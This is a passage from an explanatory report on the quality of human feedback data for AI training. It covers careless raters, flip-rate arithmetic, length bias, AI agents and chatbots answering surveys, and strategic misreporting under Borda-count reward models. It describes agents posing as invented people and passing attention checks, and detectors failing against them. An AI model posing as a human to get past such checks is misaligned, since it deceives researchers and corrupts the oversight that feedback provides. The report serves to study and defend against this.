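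Test questions can also change how people answer other questions. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, ran contests in which 290 people looked for cancerous blood cells in images. A third were test images with known answers, and people learned immediately whether they had got these right. Of the unlabelled images, 20% showed cancerous cells. When 20% of the test images also showed cancer, people missed about 35–40% of the cancerous cells and raised false alarms on 10–15% of the healthy ones. When half of the test images showed cancer, they missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms. Raters looking for rare harmful replies might respond to feedback in the same way, so a developer has to consider how common harmful replies are among the test questions.

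Hidden questions are little use where the developer has no answer key. If a respondent says that the AI bookkeeper should call the police, the developer can't mark that answer wrong. The developer can ask whether the manager in the example had been accused or convicted, but a correct answer shows only that the respondent read that part.

### Response times and identical answers

Nobody can read two 200-word replies in four seconds, so very fast answers are a warning sign. But it is hard to decide what counts as too fast. If one reply is gibberish, four seconds is enough to choose between them, and people who already have an opinion on a question answer faster than people who have to form one.

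One way to set a response-time cutoff is to find the speed at which answers stop being consistent with each other. In *Ecological Momentary Assessment of Mental Health Problems Among University Students*, students repeatedly reported their mood, typically spending 3.9 seconds per item. People who feel more anxious usually feel less relaxed, but this relationship disappeared in questionnaires completed at one second per item or less. Only 44 of 33,626 questionnaires (0.13%) were that fast. A cutoff this strict rarely flags a careful respondent, but it misses anyone who clicks at random every two seconds or lets the timer run while doing something else.

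Average response times also hide carelessness that starts late. If a rater spends 90 seconds on each of the first 150 comparisons and 5 seconds on each of the last 50, the average is still about 69 seconds. The developer has to look at the times for individual comparisons to see the change.

Identical answers in a row are easier to count but not much easier to interpret. In the pre-tests for *A dataset on radical and extremist attitudes in Europe*, 11.3% of respondents gave the same answer to all six items in a set about right-wing radicalism, compared with 1.4% for a set of ten about political attitudes. But someone who rejects all six radical statements has good reason to give the same answer each time. Identical answers are stronger evidence of carelessness if some statements contradict others, since nobody can consistently agree with all of them.

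With comparisons, the equivalent is to pick the reply on the left every time. If the software places replies at random, a careful rater's choices should split about evenly between left and right, but runs still occur by chance. Over 200 comparisons, about 17% of careful raters will pick the same side at least ten times in a row. Only about one careful rater in 6,000 will have a run of 20, so that is a much safer cutoff. Neither cutoff helps detect someone who clicks at random, because random clicks produce the same runs as careful choices.

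Goldammer and colleagues compared these signals in the experiment with the conscripts. The table shows the chance that a randomly chosen careless conscript looked more suspicious than a randomly chosen careful one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Signal | Careless in the last third | Careless throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Three absurd statements | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Average response time | 0.68 | 0.87 |
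| Longest run of identical answers | No better than chance | 0.64 |
| Consistency between items about the same trait | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| All effective signals except the absurd statements | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The combined signals detected 69% of the partly careless conscripts and 73% of the fully careless ones, again at a 5% false alarm rate. But Goldammer and colleagues appear to have fitted the combination to the same people they tested it on, which would inflate these detection rates. The conscripts were also pretending to be careless and had a reason to avoid obvious patterns like a long run of "agree", so a tired rater who doesn't expect anyone to check their answers might be easier to catch.

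Consistency was the best single signal, but rating tasks usually don't include the sets of related items needed to measure it this way. The closest substitute is to show a rater the same comparison twice.

### What wrong clicks do to the scores

A repeated comparison can help to catch a careless person, but it is more useful for estimating the flip rate. Suppose a share p of raters truly prefer reply A, and every answer has the same chance e of ending up reversed. Reply A then gets the votes of its supporters who answered correctly, plus those of its opponents who slipped:

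$$\text{recorded share} = (1-e)p + e(1-p) = e + (1-2e)p$$

If 80% of raters prefer response A to response B and each recorded choice has a 15% chance of being flipped, the recorded share for A is 0.15 + 0.70 × 0.80, or 71%. In the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between the two scores is the logarithm of the odds, so it falls from ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39 to ln(0.71/0.29) = 0.90. Raters would produce this flip rate by clicking at random on 30% of the pairs, because a random click matches their real preference half the time.

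Reply A is still ahead, but its lead over an even split has shrunk from 30 points to 21. The developer now needs about twice as many comparisons to be equally sure of the winner, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the lead, and (30/21)² is about 2.

On oversight questions, developers often care about the percentage as well as the winner, and collecting more answers doesn't correct a percentage distorted by careless ones. Suppose 2% of the public think an AI should be free to lie to its users. If one respondent in ten clicks at random, the flip rate is 5% and the survey will report 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.02, or 6.8%. More than two thirds of the apparent supporters will have clicked at random. *Careless Responding*, a paper for psychologists, warns that leaving careless people in the data often creates or inflates findings, although researchers have traditionally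 expected it only to obscure real ones.

### Estimating the flip rate from repeated items

A rater who sees the same pair twice gives matching answers if both are right or both are reversed. If the rater's opinion is fixed and the errors are independent, the expected self-agreement is

$$a = (1-e)^2 + e^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e = \frac{1-\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

Raters who agree with themselves on 80% of repeated items have a flip rate of about 11%. This is lower than their 20% disagreement rate because a slip in either of the two answers can cause a mismatch.

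In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the ten people chose the same reply again in 68% of repeated comparisons, which implies a flip rate of 20%. The formula gives a flip rate of about 15% for pairs in which they had first called one reply "much better" and about 29% for "slightly better" pairs. These figures are rough, and people may sometimes have sincerely changed their minds.

The formula also goes wrong if some raters are much more careless than others. Suppose 60% of raters never make a mistake and 40% always click at random. The careful raters match themselves every time and the random clickers half the time, so overall self-agreement is again 80%. But the random clickers get half their answers wrong, so the average flip rate is 20%, not the 11% the formula gives. The developer can tell whether carelessness is concentrated or evenly spread by calculating self-agreement for each rater,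 which is why Ghafouri and colleagues want enough repeats per person.

People who remember their first answer to a repeated question will look more reliable than they are. So will people who make the same mistake each time, for example by always picking the left-hand reply when the two replies stay on the same sides.

### How often raters agree with each other

Developers more often report how frequently two different raters pick the same reply, which would happen 50% of the time if they chose between two replies at random. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reported that researchers comparing summaries agreed with each other about 73% of the time. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues reported about 73% agreement among the contractors who produced the training data and 77% among a separate group. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant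 with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reported only about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the crowd workers whose comparisons they used.

An agreement rate alone cannot distinguish wrong clicks from real differences in preference. Two raters will agree 73% of the time if each independently picks the more popular reply with a probability of about 84%, since 0.84² + 0.16² is about 0.73. This could happen because everyone prefers that reply and 16% of the clicks are wrong, or because every click is right and 16% of people prefer the other reply. In the second case, a developer who treats the minority's answers as noise is discarding real preferences.

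Repeated items help to separate random error from real disagreement. If raters share the same tastes and have a flip rate of 20%, they will agree with each other 68% of the time, exactly as often as they agree with themselves. If they agree with each other much less often than with themselves, this suggests that they have different tastes or understand the question differently. In the more recent ratings in PRISM and *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, people were far more consistent with themselves than with each other, so random slips can't explain most of the disagreement in either case.

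### When careless people make the same mistake

A majority vote reduces independent errors but magnifies shared ones. When each rater has a probability p of being right, a majority of three is right with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

For raters who are right 70% of the time this gives 78%, and a majority of five is right 84% of the time.

When each rater is more likely to be wrong than right, the majority is right less often than a single rater. In some blocks of an earlier laboratory experiment that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, only 10% of the cells were cancerous, and people missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones. Majorities of three, five and seven missed even more, because the rarity of cancer, rather than random clicking, had led most people to drift towards answering "not cancerous".

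Length can have a similar effect on comparisons of AI replies. A longer reply looks like more work went into it, so a rater who doesn't want to read either reply can easily just pick the longer one. Suppose 60% of people would prefer the short, correct answer about rice if they read both. If a careless fifth of raters click at random, the short answer gets 0.80 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.50, or 58% of the votes, and still wins. If that fifth always pick the longer reply instead, the short answer gets 0.80 × 0.60, or 48%, and loses.

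Correcting for random error doesn't fix the underestimate of support for the short answer. A developer who assumes that the careless fifth click at random will use a flip rate of 10%. Solving the earlier formula for p then gives (0.48 − 0.10)/0.80, or 47.5%, which is even further from the true 60% than the uncorrected 48%.

Answer length has strongly influenced real reward models. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (*A Long Way to Go*, 2023) found that training language models with a reward for length alone reproduced most of the improvement they had measured from ordinary RLHF. Careless raters may not be the only reason, since many people sincerely like detail and longer answers are often more complete.

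Raters who always choose the longer reply are hard to catch. They give the same answer whenever an item is repeated, agree perfectly with each other, and can pass an attention check if they read the instructions. Hidden questions with known answers can expose them, but only if the developer balances the lengths so that the longer reply is right in half of the pairs. These raters then score 50%, whereas they could score 80% without reading any replies if the longer one were right in 80% of the pairs.

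## Detecting answers written by AI

A rater who copies a chatbot's verdicts can look like one of the best on a project, because the chatbot processes the full text, usually gets facts right, and passes most attention checks.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, distinguish three situations that researchers often treat as one. A person may answer a survey with some help from an AI, typically on questions that ask for written text. A person may also give a survey link to an AI agent, a language model that can operate a web browser, and have it fill in the form. Or agents may hold their own accounts on a survey panel, a pool of people who have signed up to answer surveys for money, and complete one survey after another without human involvement. Anyone can ask a chatbot for help, but an agent with its own account has to pass the panel's checks and maintain a believable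 history. Showing that an agent can fill in a form therefore doesn't establish that panels are full of agents.

### People who get help from a chatbot

Estimates of how many people get help run from 1% to more than 80%, largely because they count different things in different places.

The lowest estimate comes from direct observation. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Guntuku, 2026) matched workers' donated ChatGPT histories to records of 712,930 submissions on a research platform. Of these workers, 68% had used ChatGPT on at least one study, but it had helped with only 1% of submissions, a share that had not detectably grown in more than three years. 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. Everyone in the sample used ChatGPT every week, which probably raises the estimate. But the estimate could also be too low, because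 a ChatGPT history doesn't show help from other chatbots and the heaviest users had good reason not to donate theirs.

People seem more likely to get help with tasks that require writing. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* analysed the keystrokes of 928 people in three Prolific studies in mid-2025. About 9% submitted text that they apparently hadn't typed themselves, despite measures to deter this. Keystrokes can show that text came from somewhere else, but not whether a chatbot wrote it.

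Surveys of past use give higher figures, because they count anyone who has used AI even once. In research described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, nearly a third of Prolific participants admitted to using AI on survey questions. In Guntuku's separate survey of 2,500 workers, one in eight did.

The highest estimate comes from MTurk. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a short survey about drones and privacy and looked for signs of pasted answers or admissions of AI use. They suspected 8% of 50 Prolific participants and 83.7% of 49 MTurk participants of using AI. Two in five of the MTurk participants had closely related internet addresses, so they may not all have been separate people.

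Xu and Malkin also compared suspected AI users with everyone else, but judging by their percentages, 41 of the 46 suspected users came from MTurk, so any difference between the groups could be a difference between the platforms. Suspected users got a simple comprehension question right 67.4% of the time, compared with 90.9% for the others, although every chatbot the researchers tried answered it correctly. One explanation is that people used AI for the writing and clicked through the multiple-choice questions themselves. If so, an AI-written paragraph is also a reason to distrust the same person's multiple-choice answers.

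### Agents that can complete a survey

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent from OpenAI's o4-mini model and software that operated the survey page at a human pace. In each trial the agent played a different invented person, with an age, income, education, home state and political party. It kept a record of its earlier answers to avoid contradicting itself. When playing an 88-year-old grandmother, it reported having children but spending no time at their sports events, because they had grown up.

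Westwood gave the agent 20 attention checks, 300 times each. It made 10 mistakes in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. It also declined 97.7% of tasks that are easy for a chatbot but that most people can't do, such as reciting part of the US Constitution. But it knew 74.8% of American state capitals, which Westwood concedes is unrealistically high for a typical person.

Westwood then calculated that 10 to 52 fake responses from such agents would have been enough to put the other candidate ahead in each of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign. No agent took part in these polls, and the small numbers mostly reflect how close the polls were. If 1,600 people answer and one candidate leads by one point, the lead is 16 people, so 17 added responses reverse it. If the same number of people split 60–40 on whether an AI bookkeeper should report fraud, reversing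 the result takes 321 added responses. Westwood also notes that an attacker would need accounts that the pollster samples, and that polls that recruit people through random phone numbers or postal addresses are probably immune.

Later experiments suggest that agents don't need an expensive model to pass attention checks. Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026), in *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, ran three small open models 600 times in about three hours on a single computer. The models passed the survey's attention checks in every run. But the researchers had built the survey themselves, and its underlying code made it easy for the models to identify the kind of answer each question required.

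Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, compared nine ready-made agents, running each one 40 times. Three ran on the researchers' own computer and cost only electricity. The others cost between $0.04 and $1.81 per survey. People had received £0.75 for the same survey, so the cheaper agents could in principle earn a profit, though these costs exclude the computer and the time to set it up.

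Each of the nine agents failed at least one of the researchers' checks, but no single check reliably caught them all. Open and commercial agents tended to fail different checks. Written answers separated agents from people better than timing or numerical ratings did, but this result compares the average agent with the average person, so a researcher can't use it to estimate how many individual answers would be recognisable as an agent's.

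### Agents on real survey panels

Rothschild and colleagues object that Westwood never tested the agent inside a managed panel. Platforms such as Prolific and CloudResearch follow each account over time, check devices, and look for unusual patterns across many surveys. An agent that passes one questionnaire hasn't been tested against these checks. Rothschild and colleagues also object that Westwood withheld the code, so nobody else can repeat the tests. Publishing a tool that fakes survey answers has obvious risks, and Panda and colleagues got similar results with their own agent, but the 99.8% figure still depends on Westwood's own report.

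Two of the five critics also have interests in the matter, since one works for Prolific and the other used to advise it. The journal *PNAS*, which published Westwood's paper, rejected the critics' reply in May 2026, and they then posted it online.

Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how many online survey responses come from AI agents in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*. They used a detector made by Prolific, which also funded the study. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), the study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16% of 400 responses from MTurk. A later version of the study gives 11–16% for MTurk.

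Before the count, Prolific tested the detector on 125 surveys completed by five AI agents and 124 completed by people, and it classified all of them correctly. Even with no misses on the 125 AI-completed surveys, the true miss rate could be as high as about 2.4%. The detector's performance against an agent designed to evade it is more uncertain, since the test used four well-known AI products and one agent that Prolific had built.

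Westwood, who had declined an invitation to collaborate on the study, told Retraction Watch that outsiders couldn't verify its claims because Prolific hadn't given them access to the detector. Westwood also pointed to the company's financial stake. Prolific sells access to human participants, and its chief executive, Bradley, promises to pay customers twice the cost of any response they find was written by an AI agent.

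Gordon replied that the flagged responses showed low comprehension and consistency, whereas three chatbots that took the same survey beat humans on nearly every measure. The flagged responses therefore probably came from old-fashioned scripted bots. This is a good argument about the responses the detector caught, but it can't rule out better agents that the detector missed.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, found much higher rates using different tests. Between 6% and 41% of participants failed, depending on which of seven platforms they came from, compared with 2.4% of people who took the tests in person. If 2.4% of humans online also fail the tests, agents made up roughly 4% to 40% of the samples. But people are probably more careful in front of a researcher than at home, so some of those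 who failed may have been distracted humans. In both studies, the choice of platform mattered a great deal.

Robinson reports in *The Bots Have Arrived* that CloudResearch has also detected fully autonomous agents on its platforms, accounting for less than 0.1% of traffic. Most were easy to catch, but a handful were sophisticated. CloudResearch sells access to survey participants and doesn't disclose how it detects agents, so Westwood's objections to the Prolific study also apply here.

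Strange data can also cause false alarms. A group led by Van der Stigchel suggested in 2026 that unusual response times in one of its Prolific datasets might come from bots. In *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, Chetverikov (2026) reanalysed the data alongside results from a similar offline task and found the concern unfounded. The group accepted in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* that its markers couldn't establish that bots were present. It then showed on video that bots could complete three typical experiments. This supports its original warning about what agents can do, but doesn't show how many are doing it.

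### Detectors and their false alarms

People can often recognise AI-written text, but not reliably enough to judge a single answer. In *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* (Lebrun, Temtsin and colleagues, 2024), participants correctly identified whether a person or AI had written a text 76% of the time. If AI wrote 100 of 1,000 answers, a reviewer with that accuracy on both kinds of text would correctly flag 76 answers and wrongly flag 216 that people wrote.

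Detection software also struggles with text from a better-prepared AI. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, mixed AI-generated answers to three real surveys with genuine ones. Existing detectors easily caught simple uses of a chatbot, but performed close to chance when an AI agent played one consistent person throughout. A detector that combined several clues from each respondent's whole questionnaire scored on average 0.14 higher than the best existing one, on a scale from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect).

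Another approach is to ask questions that people find easy and current AI systems find hard, such as ones that exploit weaknesses in how models process images. *Brief Commentary*, an article about such questions, reports that they caught 97.1% of 526 agents, while ordinary attention checks caught 2.3%. These questions also flagged 4.1% of 1,007 human participants.

That false alarm rate is low enough for MTurk but not for a platform with few agents. If 1% of 10,000 respondents are agents, the questions will catch 97 of the 100 agents and wrongly flag about 406 humans, so about four out of five flagged respondents will be human. If 16% are agents, the questions will catch about 1,554 of them and wrongly flag 344 humans. The questions also need regular replacement, since a new model may solve ones that earlier models could not.

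Many answers contain no text. Half of the assisted submissions that Guntuku observed involved picking from fixed options, which the platform's AI detector didn't cover. Most comparisons of AI replies also require only a click, so a rater can ask a chatbot which reply is better and select it. Written explanations give a developer something to inspect, but a rater can ask the chatbot to write those too.

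### Paid raters who use AI

Laboratories and their suppliers already dismiss people for using AI to write their answers. In *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, an article for the news site 404 Media, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects. Two said that people had lost their jobs for using AI. One of the three said it happened "all the time", and that in a group of thousands "there are tons that have been caught". Another had used AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work.

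Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers. Mercor told Cox that its contracts forbid using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. Neither Mercor nor the contractors said how many people had been dismissed. An internal document mentions projects with more than ten thousand contractors, so even hundreds of dismissals could be a low rate. Nobody knows how many AI-written answers went unnoticed.

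Contractors also review each other's work, and a document that Cox obtained tells these reviewers not to use GPTZero or any other AI detector, because "they are not reliable". They have to judge the overall pattern from signs such as repetitive wording, certain punctuation and very fast work. They can't use AI in their own reviews either, even for grammar or translation. The document also tells them not to explain their suspicions to the person they are reviewing, since this would make AI use easier to hide. Without an explanation, it is hard for someone who simply writes like a chatbot to object.

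Reviewers may have little evidence to judge by when the work is a series of clicks, because random and deliberately bad choices look like ordinary ones in the data. A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox that they sometimes chose at random and sometimes deliberately picked the worst output.

### What is lost when a chatbot answers

A chatbot's verdict may well be better than the rater's own. Someone who knows nothing about food safety would probably judge the two rice replies more accurately with a chatbot's help, and developers already use AI models to judge outputs. But a developer who wants a chatbot's verdict can get one directly for far less money, and would then know that it came from a chatbot.

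A less obvious problem is that raters who use the same chatbot make the same mistakes. In the earlier example, eleven independent raters who were each right 70% of the time had a correct majority about 92% of the time. If five of them switch to a chatbot that is right 80% of the time and gives all five the same answer, each of the five becomes more accurate, but the majority is right only 82% of the time. When the chatbot is wrong, the other six raters must all be right to outvote it, which happens only 12% of the time.

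AI-written answers also hide some of the variety in people's views. Suppose half of the public thinks an AI bookkeeper that finds fraud should tell the finance director, 30% think it should call the police, and 20% think it should tell nobody. If a fifth of respondents paste the question into a chatbot that always recommends the finance director, support for that option rises from 50% to 60%, while support for the police falls from 30% to 24%. The organisers would see nothing odd in these results. Unlike random clicks, which push the three options towards equal shares, the chatbot's answers make agreement on one option look stronger than it is.

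Real surveys provide some evidence of this sameness. In Xu and Malkin's study, suspected AI users' written answers were more alike in meaning than other participants' answers, with an average similarity of 0.54 against 0.35, where identical texts would score 1. The suspected users were also more comfortable with drones capturing their image in private spaces such as bedrooms, and less likely to support strict data rules. But most of them came from MTurk, and some may have clicked at random on the opinion questions, so chatbot use may not explain these differences in views.

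Human feedback is also supposed to be an outside check on the AI. If a model has wrongly learned that cooked rice keeps for two weeks, a rater who asks that model which reply is better will probably pick the wrong one, and training will reinforce the error. Copied answers can also make an AI judge look better than it is. Suppose the judge agrees with real human choices 75% of the time, but a fifth of the "human" choices come from raters who copied the judge's answer. The measured agreement rises to 0.80 × 75% + 0.20 × 100%, or 80%, and the developer may decide that it needs fewer people.

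### Which defences have evidence

**Verified identity** makes it harder to run many fake accounts, and the gap between MTurk and other platforms is consistent with this. Gordon and colleagues also found that panels which recruit and manage their own participants had better human data than marketplaces that get theirs from other sources. But these platforms also differ in pay, rules and users, so we can't tell from the comparison how much identity checks contribute.

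A weak identity check can increase the share of bogus respondents. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) describes a Pew Research Center test in which 11,114 people took an online survey and Pew tried to match their names and addresses to a national voter file. When Pew kept only the 3,977 people it could match, the share who said yes to at least 10 of 15 questions, a sign of bogus answers, rose from 7% to 12%. Many honest people had refused to give their details, while some bogus respondents gave details that matched, possibly someone else's. Four trap questions, such as whether the person had visited the International Space Station, cut the share to 1%. These questions would be less useful against AI, since Westwood's agent never claimed to have done anything impossible.

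Polls that recruit people offline by random sampling are generally immune to bogus respondents, according to Mercer. A public consultation could recruit this way by sending invitations to random addresses. This would keep out AI agents that sign themselves up, but it wouldn't stop an invited person from asking a chatbot what to say.

**History across surveys** helps because a small group of people does much of the cheating. A reviewer who judges 76% of single texts correctly can be far more certain after reading ten from the same person. If the developer acts only when the reviewer flags at least eight of the ten as AI-written, and the reviewer's errors are independent, the developer will catch 56% of people who always use AI and wrongly accuse about one honest person in 3,000. The real false alarm rate would be higher, because an honest person who writes like a chatbot would look suspicious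 every time.

A worker's history is useful only if someone records the problems. Guntuku found that workers were virtually always paid for AI-assisted submissions, even when the instructions prohibited AI, and that overall approval rates were similar for assisted and unassisted work. An approval rating is therefore a poor indicator of whether a worker uses AI. Researchers sometimes act on their suspicions. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era? (2026)*, 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers said they had seen AI-written ones, and 17 of those 44 had rejected submissions. Most relied on the style of the text, which is weak evidence for withholding someone's pay.

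**Design that discourages AI use** has the least conclusive evidence. Xu and Malkin tested several changes to their survey:

| Version of the survey | Platform | Suspected AI users |
|---|---|---|
| Five minutes | Prolific | 8% |
| Ten minutes | Prolific | 2% |
| Five minutes, with a request not to use AI | Prolific | 0% |
| Five minutes | MTurk | 83.7% |
| Five minutes, with copying and pasting disabled | MTurk | At least 27.5% |

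The drop from 8% to 0% after the request was a difference of four people and could easily be chance. Disabling copying and pasting seems to have reduced AI use on MTurk, although the researchers had to estimate it differently once people couldn't paste. But 29.4% of the responses in that version were low quality, including answers like "traffic jam" to a question about data policy. Xu and Malkin advise leaving copying and pasting enabled and recording when people use it.

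*Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) reports more encouraging results from Prolific. In a pilot, 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with a written question. In the main study, which blocked copying and pasting and added several bot checks, 4.7% tried to do either. Participants weren't randomly assigned to the two studies, and people copy text for many reasons, so the difference doesn't measure how much AI use the blocks prevented. Some participants who passed every check still gave identical nonsensical answers.

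Requests had a clearer effect on commercial AI agents. When Xu and Malkin's survey asked for answers without AI, Claude's agent declined in all 30 attempts and Perplexity's completed only 7 of 30. Gemini's agent had already refused the ordinary version. Across all versions, agents admitted to using AI in 61 of the 63 surveys they finished. The agents in Rilla and Nussberger's experiment rarely admitted it, but they had been instructed to identify as human. Asking about AI use may therefore catch someone who casually hands a survey to a commercial agent, but it won't catch anyone determined to hide it. The people suspected of using AI on Prolific all denied it, although they had been promised that their answer wouldn't affect their pay.

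Xu and Malkin kept pay at $15 an hour in both the short and long surveys, and didn't vary time limits or let people skip questions they couldn't answer and still be paid. Pay, time limits and paid skipping may matter more than a request not to use AI when a paid rater has 40 seconds to judge two long replies about an unfamiliar subject. The contractor with the termination letter told Cox about needing "a little boost" and feeling "no joy in the work".

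## How respondents gain by misreporting

A strategic respondent gives a false answer because they expect it to bring the result closer to what they really want. People who click at random or paste in a chatbot's verdict, by contrast, mostly want to finish and get paid. Strategic respondents may read the question more carefully than anyone else, so attention checks won't catch them, and they don't need an AI to write their answers.

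### When a false answer pays

Suppose a developer asks people how strict an AI bookkeeper should be about irregular payments, from 0 (report nothing) to 100 (report everything). Someone whose real answer is 80 gains by answering 100 only if they care what the AI does, can guess how the developer will combine the answers, and can shift the result. A paid rater who will never use the product and doesn't know how the answers will be used has little to gain. A shareholder who has lost money to fraud has more reason to exaggerate, especially if the developer has promised to adopt the average answer.

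People give false answers for other reasons too, and these call for different remedies. A rater who answers 50 every time to get through the job might answer more carefully with fairer pay or more time. Someone who privately thinks 30 is enough may answer 90 to avoid seeming soft on fraud, and might tell the truth in an anonymous survey. Anonymity doesn't help against strategic answers, because the respondent is trying to change the result rather than win approval. Unlike a saboteur, who wants the AI to turn out badly, a strategic respondent wants it to turn out well by their own standards and would answer honestly if that served them better.

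Strong views alone don't make an answer strategic. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists ideologically motivated raters alongside inattentive and strategic ones, but an activist who wants every irregularity reported is being honest when they answer 100. Someone who wants 80 but exaggerates gives the developer the same number. Asking again won't tell the two apart, since both will probably repeat 100.

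### Pulling an average

Suppose five people answer the question and their ideal levels are 20, 40, 50, 60 and 80. If they all answer honestly, the mean is 50. If the person who wants 80 reports 100 instead, the mean rises to 54, which is closer to 80. This person only needs to know that the mean will end up below 80 to know that reporting a higher number helps.

The person who wants 60 has to calculate more carefully. If the last person reports 100, they can bring the mean to exactly 60 by reporting 90, whereas reporting 100 would raise it to 62. The three people who answered honestly are each 10 points further from their ideal than before.

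Those three can exaggerate too. If everyone exaggerates as much as helps them, the reports become 0, 0, 50, 100 and 100, and the mean returns to 50. Nobody can then do better by changing only their own answer. The developer gets the right average but would wrongly conclude that most people hold extreme views, when three of the five wanted something between 40 and 60. In a less balanced group, the average changes too. If four people want 70 and one wants 0, honest answers give a mean of 56, but the four can raise it to 70 by each reporting 87.5.

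One person has much less influence in a larger group. Among 1,000 respondents, someone who reports 100 instead of 80 raises the mean by only 0.02 points, which gives them little reason to lie. If 100 of them do it, the mean rises by 2 points. Strategic answers are therefore a bigger concern when the group is small or when people coordinate. The incentive to exaggerate also depends on how the answers are combined. The median of the original five answers is 50 whether or not the last person exaggerates.

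### Voting down a rival

People can also misreport when they rank options instead of giving numbers. Suppose the AI bookkeeper has found a suspicious payment, and five people rank whom it should tell: the finance director (A), the outside auditor (B) or the police (C). Three people rank A over B over C. The other two distrust the company's management and rank B over C over A. The developer uses the Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it.

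| Option | Points if everyone is honest | Points if two of A's supporters put C above B |
|---|---|---|
| A: finance director | 6 | 6 |
| B: outside auditor | 7 | 5 |
| C: police | 2 | 4 |

With honest answers, the auditor wins by 7 points to 6, because nobody ranks the auditor last. If two of A's supporters falsely put the police above the auditor, A wins by 6 points to 5. The false answers don't involve A, so a developer who examined only the answers about A would find them all honest.

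The new result isn't obviously worse. Three of the five people prefer A to B, and three prefer A to C, so A would have won a straight vote against either. With the lie, the majority gets its first choice, and the other two people get the option they ranked last.

Misreporting can also backfire. Suppose all three of A's supporters put C above B, and B's two supporters put C first to stop A. The police (C) then win with 7 points, ahead of the finance director (A) with 6 and the auditor (B) with 2. Calling the police was nobody's true first choice, and three of the five thought it the worst option. To gain by misreporting, A's supporters therefore need a good idea of which option is A's main rival and how the others will vote.

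### How a reward model counts votes

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that fitting a single reward model to people with different views amounts to holding an election by Borda count. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but isn't an input to the reward model. The rater's identity is one example, because developers pool everyone's comparisons and leave out who made them.

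Write p(a, b) for the share of people who prefer reply a to reply b, and N for the number of possible replies. The Borda count of a reply is then its average share of the vote:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{b} p(a,b)$$

According to the theorem, the reward model scores reply a above reply b exactly when a has the higher Borda count. Training a Bradley–Terry model produces scores that predict the number of wins each reply actually had. A higher score always predicts more wins against the same opponents, so replies with more actual wins get higher scores. The theorem also holds with a small penalty on extreme scores.

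In the bookkeeping example, suppose each of the five people compares all three pairs of options. The finance director wins 60% of the comparisons with each rival. The auditor wins 40% against the finance director and 100% against the police, for an average of 70%. Fitted to these honest answers, the Bradley–Terry model scores the auditor about 0.31 above the finance director and predicts that 58% of people would choose the auditor over the finance director, although only 40% did. The two false answers about the auditor and the police put the finance director ahead by about 0.27.

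The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, an equal chance of drawing every pair, and a reward model that can give each reply any score. In practice, the developer chooses a limited number of pairs for raters to compare, and a neural network tends to give similar replies similar scores. A rater who wanted to misreport in this way would also have to recognise the main rivals of the replies they liked. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that learned scores closely followed the Borda count in a small simulation. The Borda count is therefore a guide to how a real reward model treats disagreement, but it can't predict exactly what one false answer will do.

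Comparisons also don't record how much people care, which can give a minority a reason to lie. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from its users' choices. Most users are well off and slightly prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. A few users badly need that information, but an honest vote for it counts no more than a vote against it. They could try to improve its chances by voting down its closest competitor. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the Borda count is known to create incentives to misreport, but they didn't test whether raters act on them.

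#### When honesty is the best policy

The trick in the bookkeeping example works because the developer adopts the option with the highest score. Suppose instead that the finished AI faces each of the three pairs equally often and picks between the two options with the probabilities that the Bradley–Terry model gives. The two false answers then don't change how often it picks the finance director, which stays at 60% of the pairs that include that option. But the auditor's share falls from 70% to 50%, and the police's share rises from 20% to 40%. A's supporters like the police least, so their false answers only make them worse off.

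Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) proved in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that ordinary pooled RLHF is strategyproof, meaning that nobody can gain by misreporting, if four conditions hold. Raters must always choose the option they prefer, the finished model must face the same mix of choices as the raters did, and it must answer in proportion to their votes. Each person's value for an option must be a weighted sum of the option's features.

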